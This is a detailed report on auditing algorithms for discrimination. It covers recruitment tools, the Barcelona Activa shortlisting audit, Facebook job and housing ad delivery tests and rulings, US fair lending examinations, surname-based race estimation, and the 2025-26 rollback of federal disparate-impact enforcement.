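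Guessing ethnicity from names is unreliable and intrusive, but a provider that wants to check for bias may have no better data. New York's ban on inferred data avoids these errors but leads some employers to use invented applicants instead. Asking applicants through an independent third party, as He and colleagues proposed, seems better than either.

The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. According to its announcement (2024), the companies accepted all the recommendations in full or in part. Each audited company has to write an action plan stating how and when it will make the changes, and who will make them. The ICO does not publish its detailed findings, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether a given company made the changes it agreed to.

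Inspections of this kind are efficient because a change at one provider can help applicants to every employer that uses its tool. But companies that volunteer are probably more careful than those that don't. The ICO's published findings also concern practices and do not establish whether any particular tool led employers to interview fewer women or fewer members of an ethnic minority. An auditor would need decision records to determine that.

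### An employment agency in Barcelona

An audit published in August 2026 used such records to follow candidates through a whole recruitment process. Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, runs a service that finds candidates for employers by searching TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry paired one candidate with one vacancy and recorded how far the candidate got. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, an audit firm, and the EU paid for the research.

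| Stage | What the auditor could see |
|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Sector, salary band and type of contract |
| 2. The agency assigns it to an analyst | No criteria for comparing one analyst's decisions with another's |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Nothing, because nobody recorded them |
| 4. The analyst searches TalentClue | Neither the ranking method nor the filters the analyst used |
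| 5. TalentClue returns matching profiles | Who matched, but not who was left out |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Who was on it, but not why |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Incomplete results |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. The shortlists were less equal:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
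|---|---|---|---|
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

For jobs paying less than €15,000, the rates were almost identical. The gap in the best-paid jobs passes the four-fifths rule, but Galdón-Clavell calculates that chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. That calculation probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats each entry as independent and the same person can appear in many entries.

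Other results are weaker. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but this figure comes from 285 entries, of which about ten were successful. The records contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the data.

The gap between men and women also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, partly because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. But if men and women applied in roughly equal numbers each year, the impact ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, so women's relative position did improve. An audit of only one of those years would have been misleading about the other.

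The audit doesn't establish who or what caused the gaps. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, a quarter of the entries lacked the candidate's sex, and TalentClue would not disclose how it ranks people, so its ranking may have been fair or unfair. Even a fair ranking would not have guaranteed fair outcomes, because employers wrote the job requirements, and analysts chose the search terms and picked from the results. The platform also let analysts filter by sex and age, much like some of the tools the ICO inspected.

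Galdón-Clavell's argument that an audit under Local Law 144 would have cleared this system is not quite right, because the law requires ratios by race and for combinations of race and sex, and an auditor would normally calculate them at the step where the tool is used. But the law might not have applied, because DCWP's guidance exempts tools that search a bank of CVs for people who have not applied for a specific job, which is largely how Barcelona Activa finds its candidates.

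Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies record their analysts' search terms and, before buying a system, require access to the provider's documentation and test results. Recording the filters too would take little extra work and would let the next auditor check whether analysts had been excluding people by sex or age.

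## Facebook's job and housing advertisements, tested from outside

An auditor can start testing whether Facebook shows job ads evenly to women and men without access to the model or any company data, because anyone can buy an ad and see figures on who saw it. Two European equality bodies have ruled against Facebook's owner, Meta, after campaigners bought such ads. In the United States, a settlement over housing ads set numerical limits on how uneven the audience could be, and an outside firm checked Meta's own figures against those limits.

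### How an ad finds its audience

The advertiser chooses a target audience, a budget and an objective, such as showing the ad to as many people as possible ("reach") or getting as many as possible to act on it ("conversion"). Each time someone in the target audience uses Facebook, the ads aimed at that person compete in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for ranking them:

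total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Suppose a garage advertises for a mechanic with a bid of 100 and a quality score of 1, and the system predicts that men will click 2% of the time and women 1%. The ad is then worth 3 in an auction for a man and 2 in an auction for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 2.5 in both, the vacancy is shown to every man and no women, even though the garage targeted both. Real auctions have many different rivals, so the split is usually less extreme, but a small difference in predicted clicks can still greatly change who sees an ad.

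### Job ads with neutral targeting

In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real vacancies in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. It took them from the job site Indeed and used gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to a lawyer for one of the later complainants, quoted in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Global Witness did not target the advertisements at either sex. The audience figures came from Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for advertisers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

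*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France, Facebook showed ads for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and ads for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The Dutch complaint cited ads for receptionists shown to women 97% of the time and ads for mechanics shown to men 96% of the time.

The contrast between the ads matters more than any single figure. If Facebook had just had more women online that week, both French ads would have been shown mostly to women. But the test can't rule out that qualifications explain the difference. Most trained mechanics are men, Facebook may know or guess its users' jobs, and a garage would reasonably want mechanics to see its ad.

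### Pairs of similar jobs

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to address this objection. They built on work by Ali, Sapiezynski and others, who had found that Facebook skewed the delivery of ads for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver even when the target audience was balanced. The new test compared two ads for nearly the same job, at employers or in industries with very different shares of women. The ads should have reached about the same share of women if the system considered only qualifications, and different shares if it had learned the usual gender mix of each employer or industry.

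In February 2021, the researchers ran three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn, each with three different audiences:

| Job | Ad expected to reach more men | Ad expected to reach more women | Significant gaps on Facebook | Significant gaps on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
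| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women are 17.9% of sales staff at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women are 62% at jewellers) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters with roughly equal numbers of men and women, and showed both ads in a pair to the same list at the same time. Factors that affected both ads equally, such as who was online and how much other advertisers were paying to reach women, therefore could not explain a difference between the two ads' results. Each ad had a budget of $50 and was shown at least 340 times.

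LinkedIn, unlike Facebook, doesn't report the sex of an ad's viewers, so the researchers made lists with only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half. They could then infer a viewer's sex from the county. They swapped the counties in other lists. LinkedIn hides counties with very few viewers, which made 31% to 44% of the impressions (showings of an ad) unusable in one set of tests.

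On Facebook, every gap went in the direction of the stereotype. LinkedIn's one significant gap barely passed the threshold, and Imana and colleagues say it went against their prediction. It may well be luck, since nine tests at the 5% level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the LinkedIn tests could also have missed a moderate skew. In one trial, women made up 49% of the identifiable impressions for Domino's (233 of 474) and 54% for Instacart (232 of 426), and the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points.

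These Facebook ads used the conversion objective, so Meta could have replied that it was only finding the likely applicants the advertiser had asked for. The researchers therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the reach objective. The gaps shrank but remained significant for at least two of the three audiences for each job, which makes it hard to blame the advertiser alone.

The jobs may not have been similar enough. A car dealer might reasonably prefer someone who knows about cars, so the delivery drivers are probably the cleanest comparison. The test also doesn't show whether Facebook's predictions were correct, since women may really have been more interested in Instacart. It also doesn't show whether the system used sex itself or something that goes with it, such as the pages a person had liked. The project took several months and cost nearly $5,000, which is little for a regulator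 but a lot for most complainants.

### The burden of proof in the Dutch case

Global Witness's own ads had no such pairing, but they were enough to win because a European rule shifts the burden of proof once there are grounds to presume discrimination. For indirect discrimination, the complainant has to show that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*), but doesn't have to explain how the algorithm works.

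The company then has to show that the figures are wrong or that the practice is objectively justified. If it does neither, it loses, even though nobody has looked inside the model.

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took their complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in 2023. On 18 February 2025, the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute treated showing job ads as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. Meta was therefore responsible for its part in delivering them, whatever the advertisers intended.

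The Institute found that the Global Witness research raised a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had not refuted it. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged that data on sex can be part of the algorithm but did not refute the point that this could promote stereotyping. If qualifications explained the gap, Meta was far better placed than Global Witness to prove it.

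The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes users and to neutralise the effect. In practice, Meta would have to audit its own outputs continually. Meta says, in a statement quoted by MediaLaws, that it does not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. That does not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted by gender and its ads still reached lopsided audiences.

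The Institute decided that Meta had to show what caused the gap and how much of it would remain among equally qualified users, and that Meta had not done so. The Institute did not answer those questions itself, so the ruling establishes somewhat less than headlines about a sexist algorithm suggest.

### The French decision

France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The Defender classified this as indirect discrimination, although the phrase sounds like direct discrimination. A finding of indirect discrimination is easier to support with outside evidence, which shows the system's effects but not its inputs.

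The Defender recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure their job ads are not discriminatory, and gave them three months to report what they had done, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta rejected the decision in November and said it was assessing its options.

Meta had argued to the Defender that its algorithm finds the people most interested in an ad, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine and not a gardening one. Napolitano reads this as presenting a choice about fairness as a matter of efficiency. The analogy is also weak, because a sports brand picks the magazine itself and readers choose to buy it, whereas these advertisers asked for a neutral audience and the women who never saw the mechanic's job had no say. Meta's estimate of interest also comes partly from past clicks, and people can't click on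 ads they don't see.

Neither decision is legally binding. The Dutch Institute issues opinions, and the French Defender makes recommendations and can publicise a refusal to follow them. Neither body can fine Meta or force it to change the algorithm. Complainants who want an enforceable order have to go to court, where the decisions would be useful evidence but would not settle the case.

### Output targets for housing ads

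On 21 June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics in choosing who saw housing ads. A court approved a binding settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The penalty hardly mattered to a company of Meta's size. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build a system, which it called the Variance Reduction System, to make the audience that saw a housing ad more like the audience that could have seen it.

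The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta calculates each group's share of all the ad impressions that these people received in that period, then compares it with the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. This is an invented example:

| Group | Share of the eligible audience's impressions | Share of this ad's impressions | Difference |
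|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| White | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The differences add up to 20, and the gap is half of that, 10%. This is the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move to other groups for the two columns to match. The settlement calls it "variance", though it isn't statistical variance. The measure doesn't detect when an advertiser's own targeting leaves a group out, because those people were never eligible to see the ad.

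Users state their own sex, but Meta has to estimate race from surnames and postcodes, a method that American fair lending examiners also use. It then adds random noise to each group's total to prevent anyone from working out an individual's estimated race. The part of the system that adjusts bids receives the noisy measurement of the gap, but not any individual's race or sex. It raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to shrink the gap while the ad is running.

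Meta and the department agreed on these targets in January 2023:

| Size of gap | Housing ads with at least 300 impressions | Housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% of ads | 91.7% of ads |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Some tolerance is reasonable. If Facebook delivered an ad at random to an audience that was half women, women's share of 300 impressions would still differ from half by more than 5 percentage points about one time in twelve.

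### Who checked the figures

The consulting firm Guidehouse acted as outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's powers were strong on paper. Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court would resolve disputes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024.

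Imana and colleagues found that Meta sent Guidehouse a table every four months with the impressions for each ad by group. Guidehouse recalculated the gaps and compared them with the targets. It had no access to Meta's internal data and bought no ads to run its own tests. Its checks would catch an arithmetical mistake, but not wrong counts in the data Meta supplied. Meta had also added noise to the counts without telling Guidehouse how much.

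The researchers tested the system themselves by running the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta forbids unlabelled housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran 36 pairs at $20 an ad, or about $1,440 in all. In the 18 pairs that measured race, every unlabelled ad had a gap above 10%, and every labelled ad had a gap below 10%, mostly below 5%. In the 18 pairs that measured sex, 15 of the unlabelled ads already had gaps below 5%, so the system had little to correct.

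This is good evidence that the system did what the settlement required, but the researchers couldn't see the eligible audience's true demographic shares, so they estimated them from the average results of the labelled ads. That method partly guarantees that the labelled ads will look close to the target. However, the estimated share of Black users, 42%, was very close to the 43% they calculated separately from the number of uploaded names that matched real accounts.

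The test also showed drawbacks that Guidehouse's data didn't include. Labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost advertisers 12% more. For the hair product, the system often narrowed the gap by showing the ad to fewer people in both groups. The researchers got better results by running a separate ad for each group with an equal share of the budget, so the loss of reach was avoidable.

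### What the targets allowed

The settlement counted impressions rather than people, so an ad's audience would count as half female if a hundred men each saw it once and one woman saw it a hundred times. The settlement also gave every ad equal weight, regardless of how many impressions it received. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political ads, as a stand-in for housing ads, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore have met the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did so, but Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed.

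Court oversight ended on 27 June 2026. There seems to be no public account of whether Meta still uses the system for housing ads, or of any extension. An extension would have been surprising, because the federal government had told its agencies in 2025 to make disparate impact a low priority.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, and the results give some idea of what to expect without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% with no label. The comparison rests on a single ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker. Anyone with a modest budget could repeat the test on housing ads today. If the housing label no longer made a difference, that would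 probably mean Meta had switched the system off.

### What only Meta's records can confirm

People who buy test ads see only the results of their own ads. Those results can show that Facebook skews who sees some ads even when the targeting is neutral, which in Europe can be enough to make Meta explain itself. But test buyers can't calculate what share of all housing ads stayed within 10%, or how many women missed job ads they would have answered. To calculate these figures, a regulator needs the delivery records for every ad, preferably with the number of different people reached.

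The regulator would also need the bid, predicted action rate and quality score from a sample of auctions to find which of them caused the skew against women. Imana and colleagues suggest giving auditors access to such outputs in a form that protects users' privacy. Meta's data on clicks would be only partial evidence of whether the skew is justified, since employers, not Meta, know which applicants were qualified.

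Test ads are still useful once a regulator has the records. A reviewer in Guidehouse's position could buy a few hundred ads under ordinary advertisers' names, so that Meta couldn't give them special treatment. The reviewer could then compare the audience figures with the ones Meta later reports for the same ads. The added noise would hide small discrepancies, but Meta would have to explain any large ones.

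## Fair lending examinations in the United States

American bank examiners can demand internal records that people who test Facebook with their own ads never see. They can also examine a lender when nobody has complained, which is why lending has the longest history of routine checks for discrimination. Until 2025, federal examiners looked for both disparate treatment (roughly, direct discrimination) and disparate impact (roughly, indirect discrimination), but they have since largely stopped looking for disparate impact.

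Two federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all types of credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the banking regulators check that lenders comply. Companies that only sell credit scores fall outside these laws, as Black and colleagues note, so a bank may be responsible for a score it did not build.

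### The steps of an examination

Suppose a bank uses a scoring model to approve or refuse personal loans. Before the 2025 policy changes, an examination would have gone roughly as follows.

The regulator first decides which lenders and products to examine. Mortgages are the easiest to screen, because federal law requires lenders to report and publish data on individual applications, including the applicant's race if known. For other loans, the regulator relies on signs such as complaints, earlier findings and how much freedom staff have to depart from the lender's rules. It then narrows the examination, for example to personal loans decided in the past year and to differences between Black and white applicants.

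Next, the examiners request refused as well as approved applications, the bank's lending rules, and a list of cases in which staff overrode the model. They also ask for documentation of the model, including its variables, what it predicts, the data used to build it, and the bank's own tests for discrimination.

The examiners then compare similar applicants. They concentrate on borderline cases, because almost any lender would approve the strongest applicants and refuse the weakest. These three files are invented:

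| Applicant | Credit score | Debt payments as a share of income | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicant | 668 | 41% | Refused the loan |
| White applicant A | 661 | 43% | Asked for proof of overtime pay, then approved the loan |
| White applicant B | 655 | 42% | Overrode the model and approved the loan |

Both white applicants had slightly worse figures than the Black applicant, and one of them got help that the Black applicant did not. Unless the bank can explain the difference in help, it is evidence of disparate treatment. But a model gives identical applications the same score, so the comparison mostly tests how the staff treat applicants.

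The examiners test the model by comparing approval rates. Suppose the bank approves 68% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants, and adjusting for credit score, income and debt reduces the gap from 16 percentage points to 3. The remaining 3 points may mean that staff treated applicants unequally. The examiners can't ignore the other 13 points, because the credit score may put Black applicants at a disadvantage that sound lending doesn't require.

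The bank therefore has to justify the gap by showing that the model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. Even then, the model may be unlawful if the bank could have used a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap. In court, the plaintiff normally has to prove that such an alternative exists. Examiners instead expected lenders, who had the data, to search for alternatives themselves and record the search.

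If the examiners find a problem, they tell the bank to fix it, and the regulator can begin enforcement proceedings if the bank doesn't. The findings stay confidential. Black and colleagues think this helps lenders and regulators speak openly, but it also prevents outsiders from learning how well the system works.

### What lenders did to prepare

Black and colleagues got around some of this secrecy by interviewing 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators. They interviewed nobody from small lenders or state regulators, and some participants may have been reluctant to describe bad practice. The interviews predate the latest rule changes. Still, the study is the first detailed account of how lenders test their models for discrimination.

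Every participant at a lender covered by the laws described a team responsible for fair lending. Lenders typically began by sorting models by risk, and they gave the deepest tests to models that approve or price loans. Staff then reviewed each variable. Some lenders kept a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of those that needed more analysis and a green list of those with a clear link to creditworthiness.

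For the riskiest models, lenders also compared results between groups, often with the same impact ratio that New York uses for hiring tools. Regulators had set no official method or threshold, and lenders' practices varied widely. One lender treated a model as low risk if the gap in predicted defaults between Black and white borrowers was no wider than the historical gap in actual defaults. That check is weak because past defaults may partly reflect worse loan terms for Black borrowers. A lawyer at another lender said the lender often did not test ordinary credit models, partly because it was unsure what it would change in response to the results.

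Examinations did more than the threat of lawsuits to make lenders do this testing. "We go through fair lending exams all the time", one lawyer explained. Examinations also influenced which kinds of discrimination lenders tested for. The law covers several characteristics besides race and sex, but according to one engineer, firms mostly tested for discrimination by those two because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

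When a lender wanted to use a model despite a disparity, its staff often wrote the regulator a memo listing the variables, test results and any alternatives, with reasons for adopting or rejecting them. Executives made the final decision and could overrule the fair lending team. Several participants thought the aim was often to produce a defensible file rather than a fairer model. An examiner who reads only the memo can't easily tell whether the lender seriously searched for a fairer model.

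Many lenders also kept data on race away from the people who built their models, for fear that using it would count as disparate treatment, and had a separate team run the tests. One engineer said modellers were told only that they had to change a model and didn't see the results that showed why. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that estimated disparities but limited how often they could use it, because someone who ran it 150 times might work out the underlying demographic information.

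### Estimating race from surname and address

Mortgage applicants can state their race, but lenders rarely have this information for other loans. They usually estimate it from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The CFPB described the method in a white paper, and lenders took this as tacit permission to use it. The formula is:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

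The first term on the right is the share of people with the surname who belong to each racial group. The second is the share of each group's members who live in the area, which is different from the group's share of the area's population. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the products to add up to 100%. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Members living in the area, per 10,000 | Product | Estimated probability |
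|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 6 | 2.40 | 79% |
| White | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 16% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 2 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Other | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 2% |

Based on surname alone, this applicant was slightly more likely to be white than Black, but adding the address reversed that. If someone with the same surname lived in an area that was home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black people, 4 in 10,000 of its white people, 2 in 10,000 of its Hispanic people and 4 in 10,000 of everyone else, the estimate would be 15% Black and 74% white. The method is therefore usually wrong about Black applicants who live in mostly white areas.

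The formula assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live, which is only roughly true. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the method relies heavily on residential segregation to tell them apart. It tends to work better for Hispanic and Asian applicants, whose surnames are often more distinctive. It can be wrong about people who take a spouse's surname, and census figures describe residents, who may differ from loan applicants.

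Even perfectly accurate probabilities about applicants' race can give the wrong gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two areas. In the first area, every applicant has an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being white, and 800 are Black. The second area is the reverse. An examiner can count each person in the first area as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one (weighting), or assign everyone to their most likely group.

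| How the bank decides | True gap in approval rates | Gap with weighting | Gap with most likely group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 60% of Black and 80% of white applicants in both areas | 20 points | 7 points | 12 points |
| Approves 60% of everyone in the first area and 80% of everyone in the second | 12 points | 12 points | 20 points |

In the first row, the bank treats Black and white neighbours differently. Weighting hides most of this difference because it assigns every applicant from an area the same mix of races. In the second row, the bank bases its decisions on area, and assigning each person to one group exaggerates the gap. An examiner can't tell from the estimates alone which error is larger. If the bank also offers mortgages, a sensible check would be to run the method on mortgage applicants who stated their race and measure its error, although these applicants may differ from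 other borrowers.

Black and colleagues argue that by accepting the method, regulators have given lenders an incentive not to ask borrowers their race, even where the law would allow it. The method also can't help with characteristics such as disability, which lenders have no comparable way to estimate.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can predict repayment about equally well but lead a lender to refuse different applicants. To find out whether a fairer model is available, a lender trains several versions and compares their accuracy and the gaps they produce between groups. The figures below are invented, and AUC is the accuracy measure used for the sepsis alerts.

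| Version | AUC | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 16 points |
| One variable removed | 0.779 | 14 points |
| Different variables and training settings | 0.775 | 10 points |
| Training that strongly penalises the gap | 0.755 | 6 points |

A lender that accepts a 1% loss of accuracy can choose the third version and cut the gap by 6 points, while one that accepts no loss will keep the current model. The tolerance therefore matters as much as the search. Black and colleagues found that firms generally set it case by case, and that some refused any loss. An outside specialist recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful, though chance alone would cause much larger differences between test samples. Others complained that lenders let their models lose 2.5% or 5% of their performance over time before retraining them, but would not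 accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

Most lenders in the study looked for fairer models by removing one variable at a time and retraining. This takes little computing, but in a complex model the remaining variables can often supply much of the same information. A few lenders trained thousands of versions and picked the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Some used race data only to choose between finished models, which their lawyers regarded as safer than using it in training.

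To carry out such a search, an auditor needs development data and the means to retrain the model. Decision records can show the 16-point gap, but they may contain only the variables that the current model uses, and a fairer model might need others. They also don't show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, much as Rotterdam did not know the truth about people it never investigated. Development data often lacks these outcomes too, so estimates of a new model's accuracy are least reliable for applicants whom the old one would have refused.

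### Showing that an alternative exists without building it

People who sue over a model rarely have the data or computing power to build an alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for claimants to estimate whether a fairer model of the same size was possible. Its legal example is employment discrimination, but a claimant in a lending case faces a similar task.

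The method looks for the frontier, meaning the lowest prediction error that any model can achieve at each gap between groups. If the contested model lies well above the frontier, a model with the same error and a smaller gap should exist. The researchers measure error by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, and fairness by the demographic parity gap. Their central result has this form:

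lowest error = size term + gap term

The size term shrinks as developers use larger models and more training data. The gap term depends on the gap and the population but not on the model's size. So the frontier keeps its shape and simply moves down as models grow, which allows a claimant to learn the shape from small models. The steps are:

1. Obtain test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's number of parameters and the amount of data used to train it.
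2. Train small models on the sample, each with a different penalty for the gap between groups, and record the error and gap of each.
3. Draw the frontier through the best results and fit the formula to it, preferably for several sizes of model and data set.
4. Put in the size of the contested model and its data set, and compare its actual error and gap with the predicted frontier.

Suppose the best small models have an error of 0.50 at a gap of 10 points and 0.48 at a gap of 16 points, and the size term lowers the predicted error by 0.05 for a model as large as the bank's. The predicted frontier is then 0.45 at 10 points and 0.43 at 16 points. If the bank's model has an error of 0.45 and a gap of 16 points, the bank could probably have reduced the gap to 10 points without losing accuracy. If the model's error is already 0.43, the method has not found a way to do this.

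The formula has seven unknown constants, so a claimant could in principle fit it with as few as seven small models. In their experiment, Cen and colleagues used 100 penalty settings, with three runs for each. They worked only with artificial data (10,000 records with 20 variables) and varied the size of the model but not of the data set. The predicted frontiers closely matched the results, even though the data violated one of the formula's assumptions. This is promising, but real loan files are likely to be messier.

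Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because a claimant's small models will rarely be the best possible, and better ones would lower the frontier. That protects the lender only if the extrapolation to a larger model is right. Several sets of constants can fit the same results, and the method gives no margin of error. The researchers also suggest that claimants may choose a curve that lies entirely below their observed results, which would make the contested model look worse.

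Courts may want to see an actual alternative rather than a prediction that one exists. Cen and colleagues suggest that the prediction could at least support a request for more data or access to the model, which seems to be its best use. A regulator with the power to demand the full development data would usually do better to make the lender run a proper search for alternatives, although it could use the prediction method to decide which lenders to ask.

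### The federal withdrawal from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB separately announced in a memo that it would no longer examine lenders for bias, or take action against them, on statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues say this essentially ended the CFPB's reviews for disparate impact, since such cases usually begin with statistics. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact too. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission followed in August 2026.

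The biggest legal change is to Regulation B, the CFPB's rules for applying ECOA. The CFPB removed its earlier recognition of an "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, and now states that ECOA contains no such test. It proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a notice to Congress from its audit office.

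The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts programmes in which for-profit lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Examiners can still look for disparate treatment, including a lender's deliberate use of a proxy for race.

The CFPB gives its reasons in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but, in the agency's view, has no wording about the effects of a lender's actions. The Supreme Court relied on such wording when it allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The CFPB also fears that lenders will consider race to avoid liability, or will hesitate to adopt cheaper and better methods because they can't predict the effect on each group. Some lenders added that examiners had applied the old test inconsistently.

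Opponents answered that Congress took the phrase "on the basis of" from a Supreme Court decision that recognised disparate impact in employment. A Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA expressly allowed courts and agencies to look at the effects of a lender's practices. One federal appeals court has held that ECOA covers disparate impact, and two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question. Opponents also argued that intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision, and that the CFPB had given no example of a lender using race to balance its results.

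Black and colleagues found in interviews that many lenders kept race data away from their modellers because they feared a disparate-treatment claim, which is the opposite of what the CFPB worries about. But some lenders used racial gaps to choose between finished models, and people who object to any race-conscious decision could reasonably object to that. On the legal question, the Senate report is strong evidence of what some legislators intended, but the Supreme Court now gives more weight to a law's text. The outcome is hard to predict, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* also says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

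Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the more recent one on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms as lenders adopt AI.

### What states and private claimants can still do

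People refused a mortgage can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court allowed such claims in 2015 and a federal agency can't overrule it. People refused a credit card, car loan or personal loan can ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Courts decide for themselves what the statute means, but these claimants now have to argue against the agency that administers it.

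States also enforce fair lending protections. On 17 September 2026, 14 state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB raised much the same concern about ECOA.

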